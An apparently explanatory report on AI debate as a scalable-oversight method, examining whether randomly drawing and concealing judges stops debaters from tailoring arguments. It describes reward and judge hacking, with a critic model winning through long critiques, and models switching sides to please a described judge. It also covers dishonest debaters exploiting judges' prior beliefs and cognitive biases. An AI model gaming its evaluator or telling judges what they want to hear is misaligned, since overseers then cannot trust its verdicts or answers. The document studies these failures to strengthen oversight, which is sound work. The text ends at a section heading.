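# Random selection and concealment of judges in AI debate

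## How AI debate works and what the judge does in it

AI debate is a method people can use to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the argument and decides which system won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work a person could not check unaided.

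AI debate is meant to address a problem that predates AI. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on human debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. This physicist has an incentive to be lazy and give wrong answers. Debate adds a second physicist, who is paid for finding fault with the first one's answers. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

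### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each plays to maximise its own probability of winning.

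The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest simply rewarding the debater who said the most useful true thing. Both debaters may defend the correct answer, so neither has to lie. But experimenters usually assign one debater a wrong answer so that they know which side should win. Below, "honest debater" means the one defending the correct answer, and "dishonest debater" means the one defending a wrong answer.

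In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says "Alaska" and Bob says "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches her answer to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

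Four statements can't cover everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. The possible arguments and replies form a tree, and a debate follows one branch of it. The hope is that two strong debaters, each looking for the branch most damaging to the other, will end up on the branch that matters, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about who is better.

Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time (quickly, even on long inputs) and returns 1 or 0. Alone, H can settle only the questions q that it can compute directly. If one debater may supply a statement x, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) = 1?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the question becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1?" If the debaters play perfectly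 and alternate for a polynomial number of statements, H can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But the proof picks H to suit the problem, so H has no prior beliefs or errors for the debaters to exploit. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave open whether human judges are good enough for anything like it to hold.

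Debate depends on people bearing out the paper's central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If they do, one can hope that at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and the evidence is mixed. Their small test, in which a machine judged debates about handwritten digits, favoured honesty. The human debates run by Barnes and colleagues did not reliably do so. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject, and this worked even on clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited human judges so that about half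 began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but more than four in ten of their verdicts were still wrong.

Some of the remaining errors have little to do with evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, heavier in jargon, more fallacious or more dependent on a first impression. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, on average over speeches for the culprit and speeches for an innocent suspect. (They kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so a randomly chosen flourish would probably do less.)

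### The verdict as a reward

A wrong verdict matters more in training than it might if the verdict only settled a question, because the verdict also changes how the debaters behave. Reinforcement learning, the usual technique, gives a system a number for each output and adjusts the system so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. In debate training, that number comes from the judge's verdict. The calculation does not include the correct answer, since developers who had it would not need a judge. Training therefore pushes a debater towards whatever the judge accepts, even when the judge is wrong.

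Not every error teaches a debater something. Take a judge who would rule for some argument with probability w, but who presses the wrong button at random in a fraction e of cases. The argument then wins with probability

(1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = e + (1 − 2e)w.

With e = 0.1, that is 0.1 + 0.8w. A better argument still earns more than a worse one, but by a smaller margin, and a debater cannot use style to make the judge's random errors more frequent. Noise may do more harm in practice than this calculation suggests. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) contains results in which learning from debate is brittle when the feedback is noisy. Still, a debater can exploit a judge's preference for longer speeches in a way it cannot exploit noise, because length then earns reward on every question, and training will produce longer speeches.

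Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge. They trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model, which stayed the same throughout, as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each attempt. For example, if six votes went to the solver, Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and her critic, Bob, received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

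When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, her peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher, and she sustained it. But in early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favored long critiques.

Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Nobody had to tell Alice or Bob anything about the judge, because they learned about it from their rewards. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in the team's blog post of the same title, conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

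A judge can also decide live questions. For example, two trained systems might argue about whether to approve a piece of code, and someone then acts on the verdict. The original proposal did not depend on this use. Irving and colleagues note that after training it is enough to stop at step 2 and take the answer, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only Alice's first response. In training, a debater meets the same judge, or the same kind of judge, repeatedly, so training can adapt its weights to habits of the judge that no one has described. The weights don't change during a single live debate, so any information the debater has about that particular judge must come from earlier training or from what it can read at the time. A judge's mistake in live use leads to one bad decision, while a mistake in training makes the debater slightly more misleading. This distinction is less clear if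 developers later train on the live verdicts.

### What a debater can know about the judge

A judge's name may be the most revealing fact about them, since a debater with access to their publications or old posts can infer much of the rest. The next most revealing is their expertise. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, with a judge who has never seen the mathematics in it. A debater who knows this can steer the debate towards steps the judge can check, or towards steps the judge must take on trust.

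Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They ask whether a debater could ever win after the opponent opens with a falsehood the judge believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs but kept them from the debaters. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the same group described the judge to the debaters before they chose a side, and the models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge.

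Past verdicts show how a judge behaves, which can differ from what the judge claims to believe. Irving and colleagues foresaw that debaters might draw on earlier debates, but argued that this would not change optimal play because a repeated zero-sum game gives no advantage over treating each round separately. This seems right for debaters who already know how the judge responds to every possible exchange. Real debaters don't know this, so they can learn from past verdicts what persuades the judge.

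Finally, a judge who takes part in the debate reveals some of their thinking to the debaters while it is still going on. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes a version in which the judge may ask clarifying questions after each round. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges commented during the debate, and the prompt for the AI debaters pointed out how directly debaters in sample transcripts had responded to those comments. Such questions and comments help the debaters clear up a judge's misunderstandings, but they also show both sides which arguments are persuading the judge.

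All of this permits tailoring, which means choosing a side, an argument or a style based on what one knows about the particular judge. In the holiday example, Alice can tailor her case regardless of which destination is better. If the judge once missed a flight because a passport came late, she should keep the debate on passports, however reliable the expedited service is. If the judge is known to love beaches, she should not have proposed Alaska in the first place.

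Tailoring arguments to the judge sometimes cancels out, since both debaters know the same things and can use the same tactics. But when the judge already leans towards one answer, the debater defending it has an advantage, because they only have to confirm a belief while their opponent has to undo it. Tailoring can also be useful. An honest debater who knows where the judge is confused can address the confusion directly, as a good teacher would. Irving and colleagues expected optimal play to include attempts to influence the judge's belief bias. They thought this would help if such bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise, but nobody has settled which is the case.

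### Two remedies and their difficulties

A few definitions first. The *pool* is the set of all judges who could be drawn for a debate, together with the probability of drawing each. If judge i comes up with probability pᵢ and would rule for Alice with probability vᵢ after a given debate, her overall chance of winning is q = Σ pᵢvᵢ, the pool average. A *panel* is several judges who decide the same debate, by vote or after discussion. A pool of a thousand people who judge one at a time contains no panel, and three people who sit together on every debate are a panel that nobody drew by chance. A *learned judge* is a model that developers train to predict human verdicts and then use in place of people for most debates. (The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment was an ordinary language model, with no such training on human verdicts.)

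The first remedy for tailoring is a *random draw* of each debate's judge from the pool. Irving and colleagues mention randomly chosen judges in passing, as voters on a panel. The second remedy is *concealment*, which means the debaters learn nothing about the judge until the debate is over. Either can be used without the other, since a randomly drawn judge may be named before the debate, and a concealed judge may be the same person every time. Together they are meant to prevent a debater from tailoring its arguments to an individual, so that the best it can do is raise q.

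Randomly selecting and concealing judges raises three difficulties. First, human verdicts cost money. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about a quarter of an hour and got at most one usable verdict from each, and the participants had no special expertise. Developers who use a learned judge to save that money again have a single judge that the debaters face every time. Second, honest debaters who don't know who the judge is can't tell which terms to explain or which misunderstandings to clear up. Third, debaters can adapt to the pool as a whole. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, lists both idiosyncratic prior beliefs and systematic cognitive biases among the flaws that human judges bring into training. Choosing a judge at random and hiding their identity makes the idiosyncrasies hard to exploit, but a bias that most of the pool shares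 remains in q, and a debater can exploit it without knowing who is judging.

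## How debaters adjust to a judge they know

If Alice knows that the judge hikes, she can defend Alaska with an argument about trails that would bore most people. How much this matters depends on how much more persuasive a hiker finds that argument, and on whether Alaska is the right answer.

### What counts as tailoring

A debater tailors when it does something for one judge that it would not do for an unknown judge from the same pool. Write m for everything the debater decides: which answer to defend, what to say and how to say it. Judge i's probability of ruling for the debater and the pool average both depend on m, so write them vᵢ(m) and q(m). A debater that knows only the pool does best by making q(m) as large as possible. A debater that knows it is facing judge i does best by making vᵢ(m) as large as possible. Averaged over the pool, knowing the judge is worth

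Σ pᵢ maxₘ vᵢ(m) − maxₘ Σ pᵢvᵢ(m)

to the debater. This can't be negative, because a debater can always ignore what it knows.

For example (with invented numbers), say half the pool likes hiking and the other half mainly wants to save money. Hold Bob's replies fixed, and let Alice's chances be as follows:

| Alice's argument | Thrifty judge | Hiker | Pool average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska is cheaper | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
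| Alaska has better trails | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If Alice doesn't know who is judging, she argues about prices and wins 60% of the time. If she does know, she argues about prices to thrifty judges and about trails to hikers, and wins 80%. Tailoring raises her win rate by 20 percentage points. If she then learns to sound more confident, and this adds 0.05 to every entry in the table, she wins 65% without knowing the judge and 85% knowing, so tailoring still adds 20 points. Hiding the judge doesn't reduce the gain from sounding confident, because a confident tone works on every judge.

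Alice can tailor her side, her argument or her style to the judge. She tailors her side by defending the answer that the judge is inclined to accept. If a debater learns to do this in training and developers then use it without a debate, it will give users pleasing answers with no opponent to object. Developers can prevent this by assigning the sides.

Debaters who are assigned a side can still choose their arguments. Alice has to defend Alaska, but she can decide whether to use her few statements on prices, trails or passports. She can also choose her style, including length, vocabulary, tone and how many figures to quote. Whether a stylistic choice is tailoring depends on the reason for it. Jargon is tailoring if the debater chose it because this judge is an engineer, but not if the debater chose it because most people find it impressive.

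The table held Bob's replies fixed, but Bob usually knows whatever Alice knows. When both debaters learn who the judge is, Alice's average chance of winning can go up or down. She gains if only she can benefit from adapting her arguments to the judge, and loses if only Bob can. Knowing the judge therefore helps whichever debater, honest or dishonest, has more arguments that appeal to some judges and not to others. A dishonest debater probably has more of these because it can make things up, but its opponent may be able to expose what it invents.

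### A judge the debaters could query

If the pool contains one judge, q and vᵢ are the same, and learning to persuade people is the same as learning to persuade this judge. The 2018 machine-judged test by Irving and colleagues is the extreme version of this case, because the debaters could try out their statements on the judge before making them.

The test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained it in advance on randomly chosen pixels and then kept it fixed. It identified the correct digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

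Both debaters saw the whole image. The honest debater claimed the true digit and the liar claimed another. They took turns revealing one pixel each, up to the limit of six or four, and the judge ruled for whichever claimed digit it scored higher. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, and they could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke.

The debaters chose their moves using Monte Carlo tree search rather than trained networks. This method, also used to play games like Go, explores many possible continuations and favours the ones that turn out well. Before every move, the search played out 10,000 continuations and got the judge network's verdict at the end of each, which is more verdicts than any human judge would be willing to give. To make the game harder for the honest debater, Irving and colleagues played it separately for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar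 the win if any of them succeeded.

Accuracy still rose, to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The judge was fixed and fairly poor, and both debaters had complete access to it, yet it was much more accurate with their evidence than with random evidence. The honest debater could use the same search as its opponent to find the pixels that would most sway this judge, and it had the advantage that its pixels really came from the digit it was claiming.

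The liar did much better when it didn't have to commit to a lie. In a second version of the game, the liar won if the judge believed any wrong digit, so it could wait to see which mistake the judge was leaning towards. The judge's accuracy then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In the six-pixel game, accuracy was 14.5 percentage points higher when the liar had to declare its side in advance.

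Search removed most of the judge's errors and concentrated the rest where a dishonest debater could find them. On random pixels, the judge's errors were scattered fairly haphazardly across the digits. In the debates, most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was especially easy.

This may be due to a flaw in the rules, although it looks like a liar discovering one judge's quirks. Irving and colleagues think the cause was probably the ban on revealing background pixels. The strokes of a 5 mostly lie along the strokes of an 8, so the best way to refute "it's an 8" is to point to a gap where an 8 would have ink, which the honest debater wasn't allowed to do. If this explanation is right, a different judge network would have made much the same mistakes, and drawing the judge at random would not have helped. Irving and colleagues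 used a single judge for each pixel limit, so we can't tell from their results whether it is right.

The test also favors honesty more than debates in English do, because the debaters couldn't misstate the evidence and the judge had no opinion about the image before the debate began.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether language models will change sides to please a judge. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a teacher catches a student cheating and must decide whether to ignore it, knowing that the student has had a hard time. They put each question to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times, and then again in different words. They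 dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145 on which every model had a stable view.

Carro and colleagues then told a model that it was about to debate one of these questions and that its goal was to convince the judge. They also gave it a description of the judge, which they had written by hand to clash with the model's own view. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution got a vindictive judge who liked vigilante justice. The model then chose which of two answers to defend. As a control, they asked for the same choice without describing the judge.

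The models rarely departed from their own views without a description of the judge, but all four did so substantially more often when given one (p < 0.0001). The same happened in consultancy, where one model argues to the judge without an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy than in debate, while the two OpenAI models did the opposite, so having an opponent didn't reliably make models stick to their views.

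The experiment shows that models will tailor their side when they have a description of the judge and an instruction to win. It doesn't show that switching works, because the actual judge, a fifth model (Claude 3.5 Haiku), never played the character that the debaters had read about. Carro and colleagues told it to be objective because they didn't want to build beliefs into the verdicts. A debater that took the vigilante's side was therefore appealing to beliefs that the judge had not been told to hold. Carro and colleagues list the effect of this choice on the win rate as an open question.

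Carro and colleagues' other results suggest that debaters had a lot to gain from choosing the right side for the actual judge. They ran many debates on each question, with different models arguing and, in the format where both debaters speak at once, with each model taking both sides. In that format the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave its more frequent answer to a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 60%, since whichever answer came up more often would count as its usual one. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its verdicts. A debater that could guess the judge's usual answer and defend it would win most of its debates, almost regardless of what it said.

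This also complicates the finding in the paper's title. All four models won more often when they defended their own view, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the models may have won more often because the judge shared those views. Language models often agree about everyday moral questions, and the screening kept only questions on which each model was firm. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly agreed with the debaters, then a model defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. GPT-5's ratings of individual arguments fit this reading. When it compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate those against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though the arguments for the model's own view won more debates.

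### How much a judge's beliefs change the verdict

Prior beliefs also matter for human judges, but their effect depends greatly on which beliefs a debater knows about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited American judges with opposing views about COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a factual claim was true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before the debate, could question the debaters during it, and gave a second verdict at the end. The debaters knew nothing about the judges beyond what came up in the conversation.

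Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The mainstream judges finished at 71.1% and the sceptics at 69.0%. After adjusting for some other differences between the judges, Rahman and colleagues estimated that a mainstream judge's odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times a sceptic's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.71. The interval is wide enough that a moderate difference is possible. Still, a dishonest debater who knew only that the judge was a COVID sceptic could apparently have inferred very little about its chances of winning.

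What the judge thought about the particular claim was far more informative. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges changed their minds, and from this one can work out how often the dishonest debater won:

| Judge's confidence before the debate | Dishonest debater's wins when the judge began right | Dishonest debater's wins when the judge began wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (0–40%) | 11.8% | 38.5% |
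| Moderate (40–70%) | 20.2% | 50.0% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 13.1% | 66.7% |

The dishonest debater won about one debate in eight against judges who were confident and right, and two in three against judges who were confident and wrong. Some of this gap must come from the claims rather than the judges, since a claim that fools people at first probably has persuasive misleading evidence. But even half the gap would be much larger than the two-point difference between mainstream judges and sceptics.

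The consultancy sessions in the same study, in which a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, show a similar pattern. An adviser with the wrong answer ended up with the judge on its side 81.1% of the time if the judge had agreed with it at the start, and 50.7% if not. For an adviser with the right answer, the figures were 89.6% and 74.7%. The gap was about 30 points for a wrong adviser and 15 for a right one. The same caution about harder and easier claims applies, and the adviser had no opponent, but the results suggest that choosing a side to match the judge's opinion helps most when that opinion is false.

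The most useful thing for a debater to know about a judge is the judge's opinion on the question at hand. Age, politics and general outlook help only as far as they predict that opinion, and in this study they may not have predicted it well. Mainstream views about the pandemic are a weak guide to how someone will answer a question about droplet sizes. Before the debate, the mainstream judges answered correctly 64.2% of the time and the sceptics 62.0%.

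### What knowing the judge adds

Rahman and colleagues measured the value of tailoring with artificial judges. For each judge, they gave GPT-4o the profile of one of their human participants, including age, education, religion, income, politics and yes-or-no answers to questions about COVID-19, and told it to judge as that person. They compared debaters who could read the judge's profile with debaters who couldn't.

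The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate does especially well when the debaters know the profile, but a difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence for that. Over a few hundred debates, chance alone would often produce a gap of this size. The safer conclusion is that the profile made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

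Unchanged accuracy does not show that tailoring had no effect, because both debaters had the judge's profile and both were the same model. If tailoring won ten extra debates in a hundred for the honest side and ten for the dishonest side, accuracy would stay the same even though twenty verdicts had changed. A more revealing experiment would give the profile to only one debater, swap which debater gets it, and count wins. It would also show whether the profile helps the dishonest debater more.

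The profile may also have been a poor guide to the judge. When GPT-4o played a participant using their profile, it agreed with that participant's verdict on the same debate 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without the profile. The profile did help in consultancy, where it raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. But if it didn't help GPT-4o match a person's verdicts in debates, it is unlikely to have helped debaters predict them.

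Some evidence suggests that personal information matters more when a model talks to a real person alone. Rahman and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), as showing that models are especially persuasive in one-to-one conversation when they know the other person's background and beliefs. This is compatible with the result for debates, because the settings differ. In a conversation, no opponent has the same information and a reason to counter the model's use of it. A persuasion trial also counts any movement towards the model's position as a success, whereas accuracy in a debate changes only if the information helps one side more than the other. Finally, a real person holds the beliefs in the profile, whereas GPT-4o was only pretending to hold them.

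Other changes to these debates had larger effects than telling the debaters about the judge. In Rahman and colleagues' study, human judges were about ten points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Giving GPT-4o someone's profile without showing it to the debaters raised its accuracy as a judge from 69.8% to 77.3%. In the moral debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the choice of debater model mattered a great deal. When both debaters spoke at once and each took both sides, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 61% of the time. When the debaters took turns instead, the judge was clearly biased towards whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings, and a debater can benefit from that bias without knowing anything about the judge.

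Tailoring may not stay small, because the debaters in all of these language-model experiments got only a short description of the judge. They hadn't seen it decide anything or been trained on its verdicts. The MNIST debaters, by contrast, had 10,000 trial verdicts before each move. Debaters in training are somewhere in between, and nobody seems to have measured how the value of knowing a judge grows with the number of verdicts a debater has seen.

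### How people prepare for a known judge

People who argue professionally or competitively put a lot of effort into studying their judges. In American school and university debating, many judges publish a "paradigm", a page explaining how they decide rounds, and debaters read it beforehand. Judges might use it to explain what speaking speed they accept, which kinds of argument they dislike, and whether they treat an unanswered argument as conceded.

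A judge's preference for having every argument answered would matter in AI debate. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered. They want exposing one flaw in the opponent's case to be enough to win an AI debate, but they worry that judges will find this rule unnatural. If a judge keeps to the competitive convention, a dishonest debater who knows this can make a dozen weak points and wait for its opponent to miss one. The tactic is risky against an unknown judge, who may follow the instructions and penalize the first bad point that the opponent exposes.

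Lawyers go further and rehearse. Before a hearing at the US Supreme Court, an advocate who can afford it will hold a moot court, a practice hearing in which people, sometimes former judges, play the justices. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tried to get language models to play the justices instead. They gave a model the facts of a real case, the legal question, the transcript of the hearing up to some point, and the name of the justice who spoke next, and asked it to produce that justice's question. They tested this on 62 cases that the court heard in the first half of 2024.

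Human raters sometimes preferred the simulated questions to the real ones, though some real remarks concern procedure or housekeeping, which makes this less impressive. Zhang and colleagues also generated questions from all nine simulated justices, three times each, in reply to an advocate's opening statement, and checked them against the legal issues raised in the real hearing. Five of the eight systems touched on more than 60% of the issues, but when a question had to cover every part of an issue to count, the best system covered only 41%.

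Most of this preparation is useful whoever is on the bench, because an advocate who practises against all nine justices learns which issues the case raises. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a profile of the justice's judicial philosophy and political leaning to the prompt, but the questions were not noticeably more hostile or friendly than when the prompt gave only the name. The models may ignore such descriptions, or the name may have been enough because the models had already read a great deal about these nine people. There is a little evidence for the second explanation, because GPT-4o asked more neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, which fits earlier research on how the two behave. Few people who might judge an AI debate have left such a long public record.

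The simulated justices also objected too rarely. Zhang and colleagues wrote test transcripts in which the advocate suddenly conceded the case and began arguing for the other side, and the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time. A debater that rehearsed with a judge like this would overestimate what a real judge would tolerate. The MNIST debaters avoided this problem because they rehearsed with the judge itself. For other debaters, the value of rehearsal depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the actual judge. Zhang and colleagues did not test their systems with real advocates, so it is unknown whether the practice improves performance.

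Predicting how someone will vote may be easier than predicting what they will ask. In American jury trials, wealthy litigants hire consultants who read prospective jurors' questionnaires and guess which side each will favour. Lawyers use these guesses to decide whom to reject and how to present the case. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared three such consultants with two simple statistical models. Mock jurors recruited online filled in a questionnaire about their background, experience and attitudes, then read a summary of a wrongful-dismissal case and gave a verdict. The models learned from 273 jurors, and the test used 137 others.

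The consultants, by majority vote, predicted 69.3% of the verdicts correctly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, got 81.8%, and a method that looks up the most similar earlier jurors got 79.6%. The error rates that Murthy and colleagues report imply that 78 of the 137 jurors gave the same verdict, so guessing that verdict every time would have scored 57%. Using the questionnaires, the consultants beat that baseline by 12 percentage points and the random forest beat it by 25.

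Every juror read the same summary, so the differences between their verdicts came entirely from the jurors. The result is good evidence that a questionnaire can reveal a leaning, and that a statistical method can detect it where experienced people miss it. This seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding that a COVID sceptic and a mainstream judge were almost equally likely to get a claim right, but the mock jurors' questionnaire asked about workplace fairness, discrimination and corporate responsibility, which are close to what the case was about. It also gave the models 29 items to work with, whereas the comparison between sceptics and mainstream judges used a single label.

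A debater would face a harder task than the random forest did. Murthy and colleagues left out jurors who wouldn't choose a side, who are probably the people a well-chosen argument could sway. Knowing that a juror leans towards the employer also doesn't tell a lawyer for the employee what would change that juror's mind. The random forest also learned from 273 earlier verdicts on the same case it was predicting, whereas a debater that gets a new question each time would need to learn things about its judges that carry over between questions.

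## Drawing judges at random, and why that differs from hiding them

Preparing for a particular judge is only worth the effort if a debater can find out who the judge is or will meet the same judge again. A random draw stops anyone from knowing far in advance who will judge a debate, but debaters could still find out before they argue unless the judge is also concealed. US courts have used random draws both with and without concealment, which makes them a useful comparison, although lawyers, unlike AI debaters, aren't trained on thousands of verdicts.

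### The 2018 suggestion

Irving and colleagues suggested random judges out of concern about belief bias rather than tailoring. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, even a good reply from Bob can fail, because it may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A majority vote of several randomly chosen judges is one of five things they list to try if people turn out to be too biased to judge well.

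They say nothing there about what the debaters know. A vote helps when one judge holds a false belief that most of the others don't, and it could help even if the debaters knew every judge's name. Presumably the judges should be chosen at random because a hand-picked group might share a false belief.

Irving and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to people who judge well, identified either by comparing them with the majority or by testing them. (They cite research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias.) If one judge decides each debate, more weight means drawing the good judges more often, so the draw is no longer even. This should make verdicts more accurate if the tests work. But if the weighting is strong enough, debaters will constantly face the same handful of judges.

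Nobody appears to have compared a randomly drawn, hidden judge with one the debaters know. Carro and colleagues came closest. They had models make choices without a description of the judge, but ran no debates from those choices, so their experiment can't show whether hiding the judge changes who wins. Rahman and colleagues ran debates with and without a profile of the judge, but the judge in those debates was always a model.

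A proper test would have to include training, because in a single debate the debaters can't tell a hidden judge who never changes from one drawn at random. The difference appears only after many verdicts.

### Four combinations

Developers can keep one judge or draw a new one for each debate, and in either case they can name the judge or not.

| | Debaters know the judge | Debaters don't know the judge |
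| --- | --- | --- |
| Same judge every time | They can prepare for as long as they like and tailor every debate | They begin with no information but learn the judge's habits from the verdicts |
| New random judge each time | They can't prepare for one person far in advance, but can tailor once they have the name | They can learn only what works on the pool |

Announcing a randomly drawn judge shortly before the debate would hamper a human debater, who needs time to research the judge, much more than a language model, which can read years of someone's posts in a few minutes. The model can't train on hundreds of that judge's verdicts in that time, but it may have done so already. If a pool has twenty judges and training runs for 10,000 debates, with the judge's name in the prompt each time, each judge decides about 500 debates. The debater can then learn a separate approach to each judge, and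 the random draw does very little to prevent this. If 10,000 judges decided one debate each, the debater could learn nothing from a name alone, though it could still learn from a description of the judge.

Hiding a judge who never changes doesn't work for long either. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the critic learned from its rewards alone that long critiques won. Debaters can learn even more when their rewards depend on how confident the judge is, as described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. If a human judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. A debater can then learn from an argument that moved the judge a little, even if it wasn't enough to win.

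### How much each measure can remove

With Bob's replies fixed, Alice's best win rate depends on whether she can choose her judge, only find out who it is, or do neither. As before, pᵢ is the chance of drawing judge i, and vᵢ(m) is that judge's probability of ruling for Alice after argument m. The right-hand column gives the figures for the holiday example with thrifty judges and hikers.

| Alice's position | Best win rate | Holiday example |
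| --- | --- | --- |
| She chooses the judge | maxᵢ maxₘ vᵢ(m) | 90% |
| She knows which judge came up | Σ pᵢ maxₘ vᵢ(m) | 80% |
| She knows only the pool | maxₘ Σ pᵢvᵢ(m) | 60% |

If Alice could choose the judge, she would always pick a hiker and talk about trails. A random draw takes that choice away, and she loses ten points. Concealing the judge then removes the twenty points she gained by tailoring her argument.

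The win rates in the table can't increase from one row to the next, because the best judge for Alice is at least as good for her as the average judge, and knowing the judge can't hurt her, since she can ignore what she knows. The last two win rates are equal only when one argument is at least as good as any other against every judge. How much concealment can lower Alice's win rate therefore depends on how much the judges differ in which arguments work on them.

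In another invented example, concealment looks better and the random draw looks useless. Judges come in three equally common types. For each type, Alice has a tailored argument that wins 80% of the time with that type and 20% of the time with the other two. She also has a general argument that wins 45% of the time with every type.

| Alice's argument | Type A | Type B | Type C | Pool average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
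| Tailored to A | 80% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Tailored to B | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Tailored to C | 20% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| General | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If Alice knows the judge's type, she wins 80% of her debates. If she doesn't, her best choice is the general argument, and she wins 45%. Concealment therefore lowers her win rate by 35 percentage points, which is the most it can here, and it does so whether she is honest or dishonest. Drawing the judge at random without concealing the type would not lower her win rate, because she wins 80% against any judge whose type she knows and so has no reason to prefer one to another.

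Adding more judges of the same types wouldn't help. If Alice doesn't know which judge was drawn, she wins 45% of the time whether the pool has three judges, one of each type, or 3,000, with a thousand of each. A larger pool makes it harder to learn about individual judges, which matters if their names might leak, but it doesn't weaken the general argument.

The general argument need not stay at 45% either. Liu and colleagues rewrote speeches without knowing who would read them, and gave each participant only one debate to judge, so they couldn't have tailored the speeches to individual readers. The rewriting still moved verdicts towards the rewritten side. They targeted biases that don't depend on knowing what a particular reader thinks, and left out confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, because it is hard to exploit through the text alone.

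#### When concealment is incomplete

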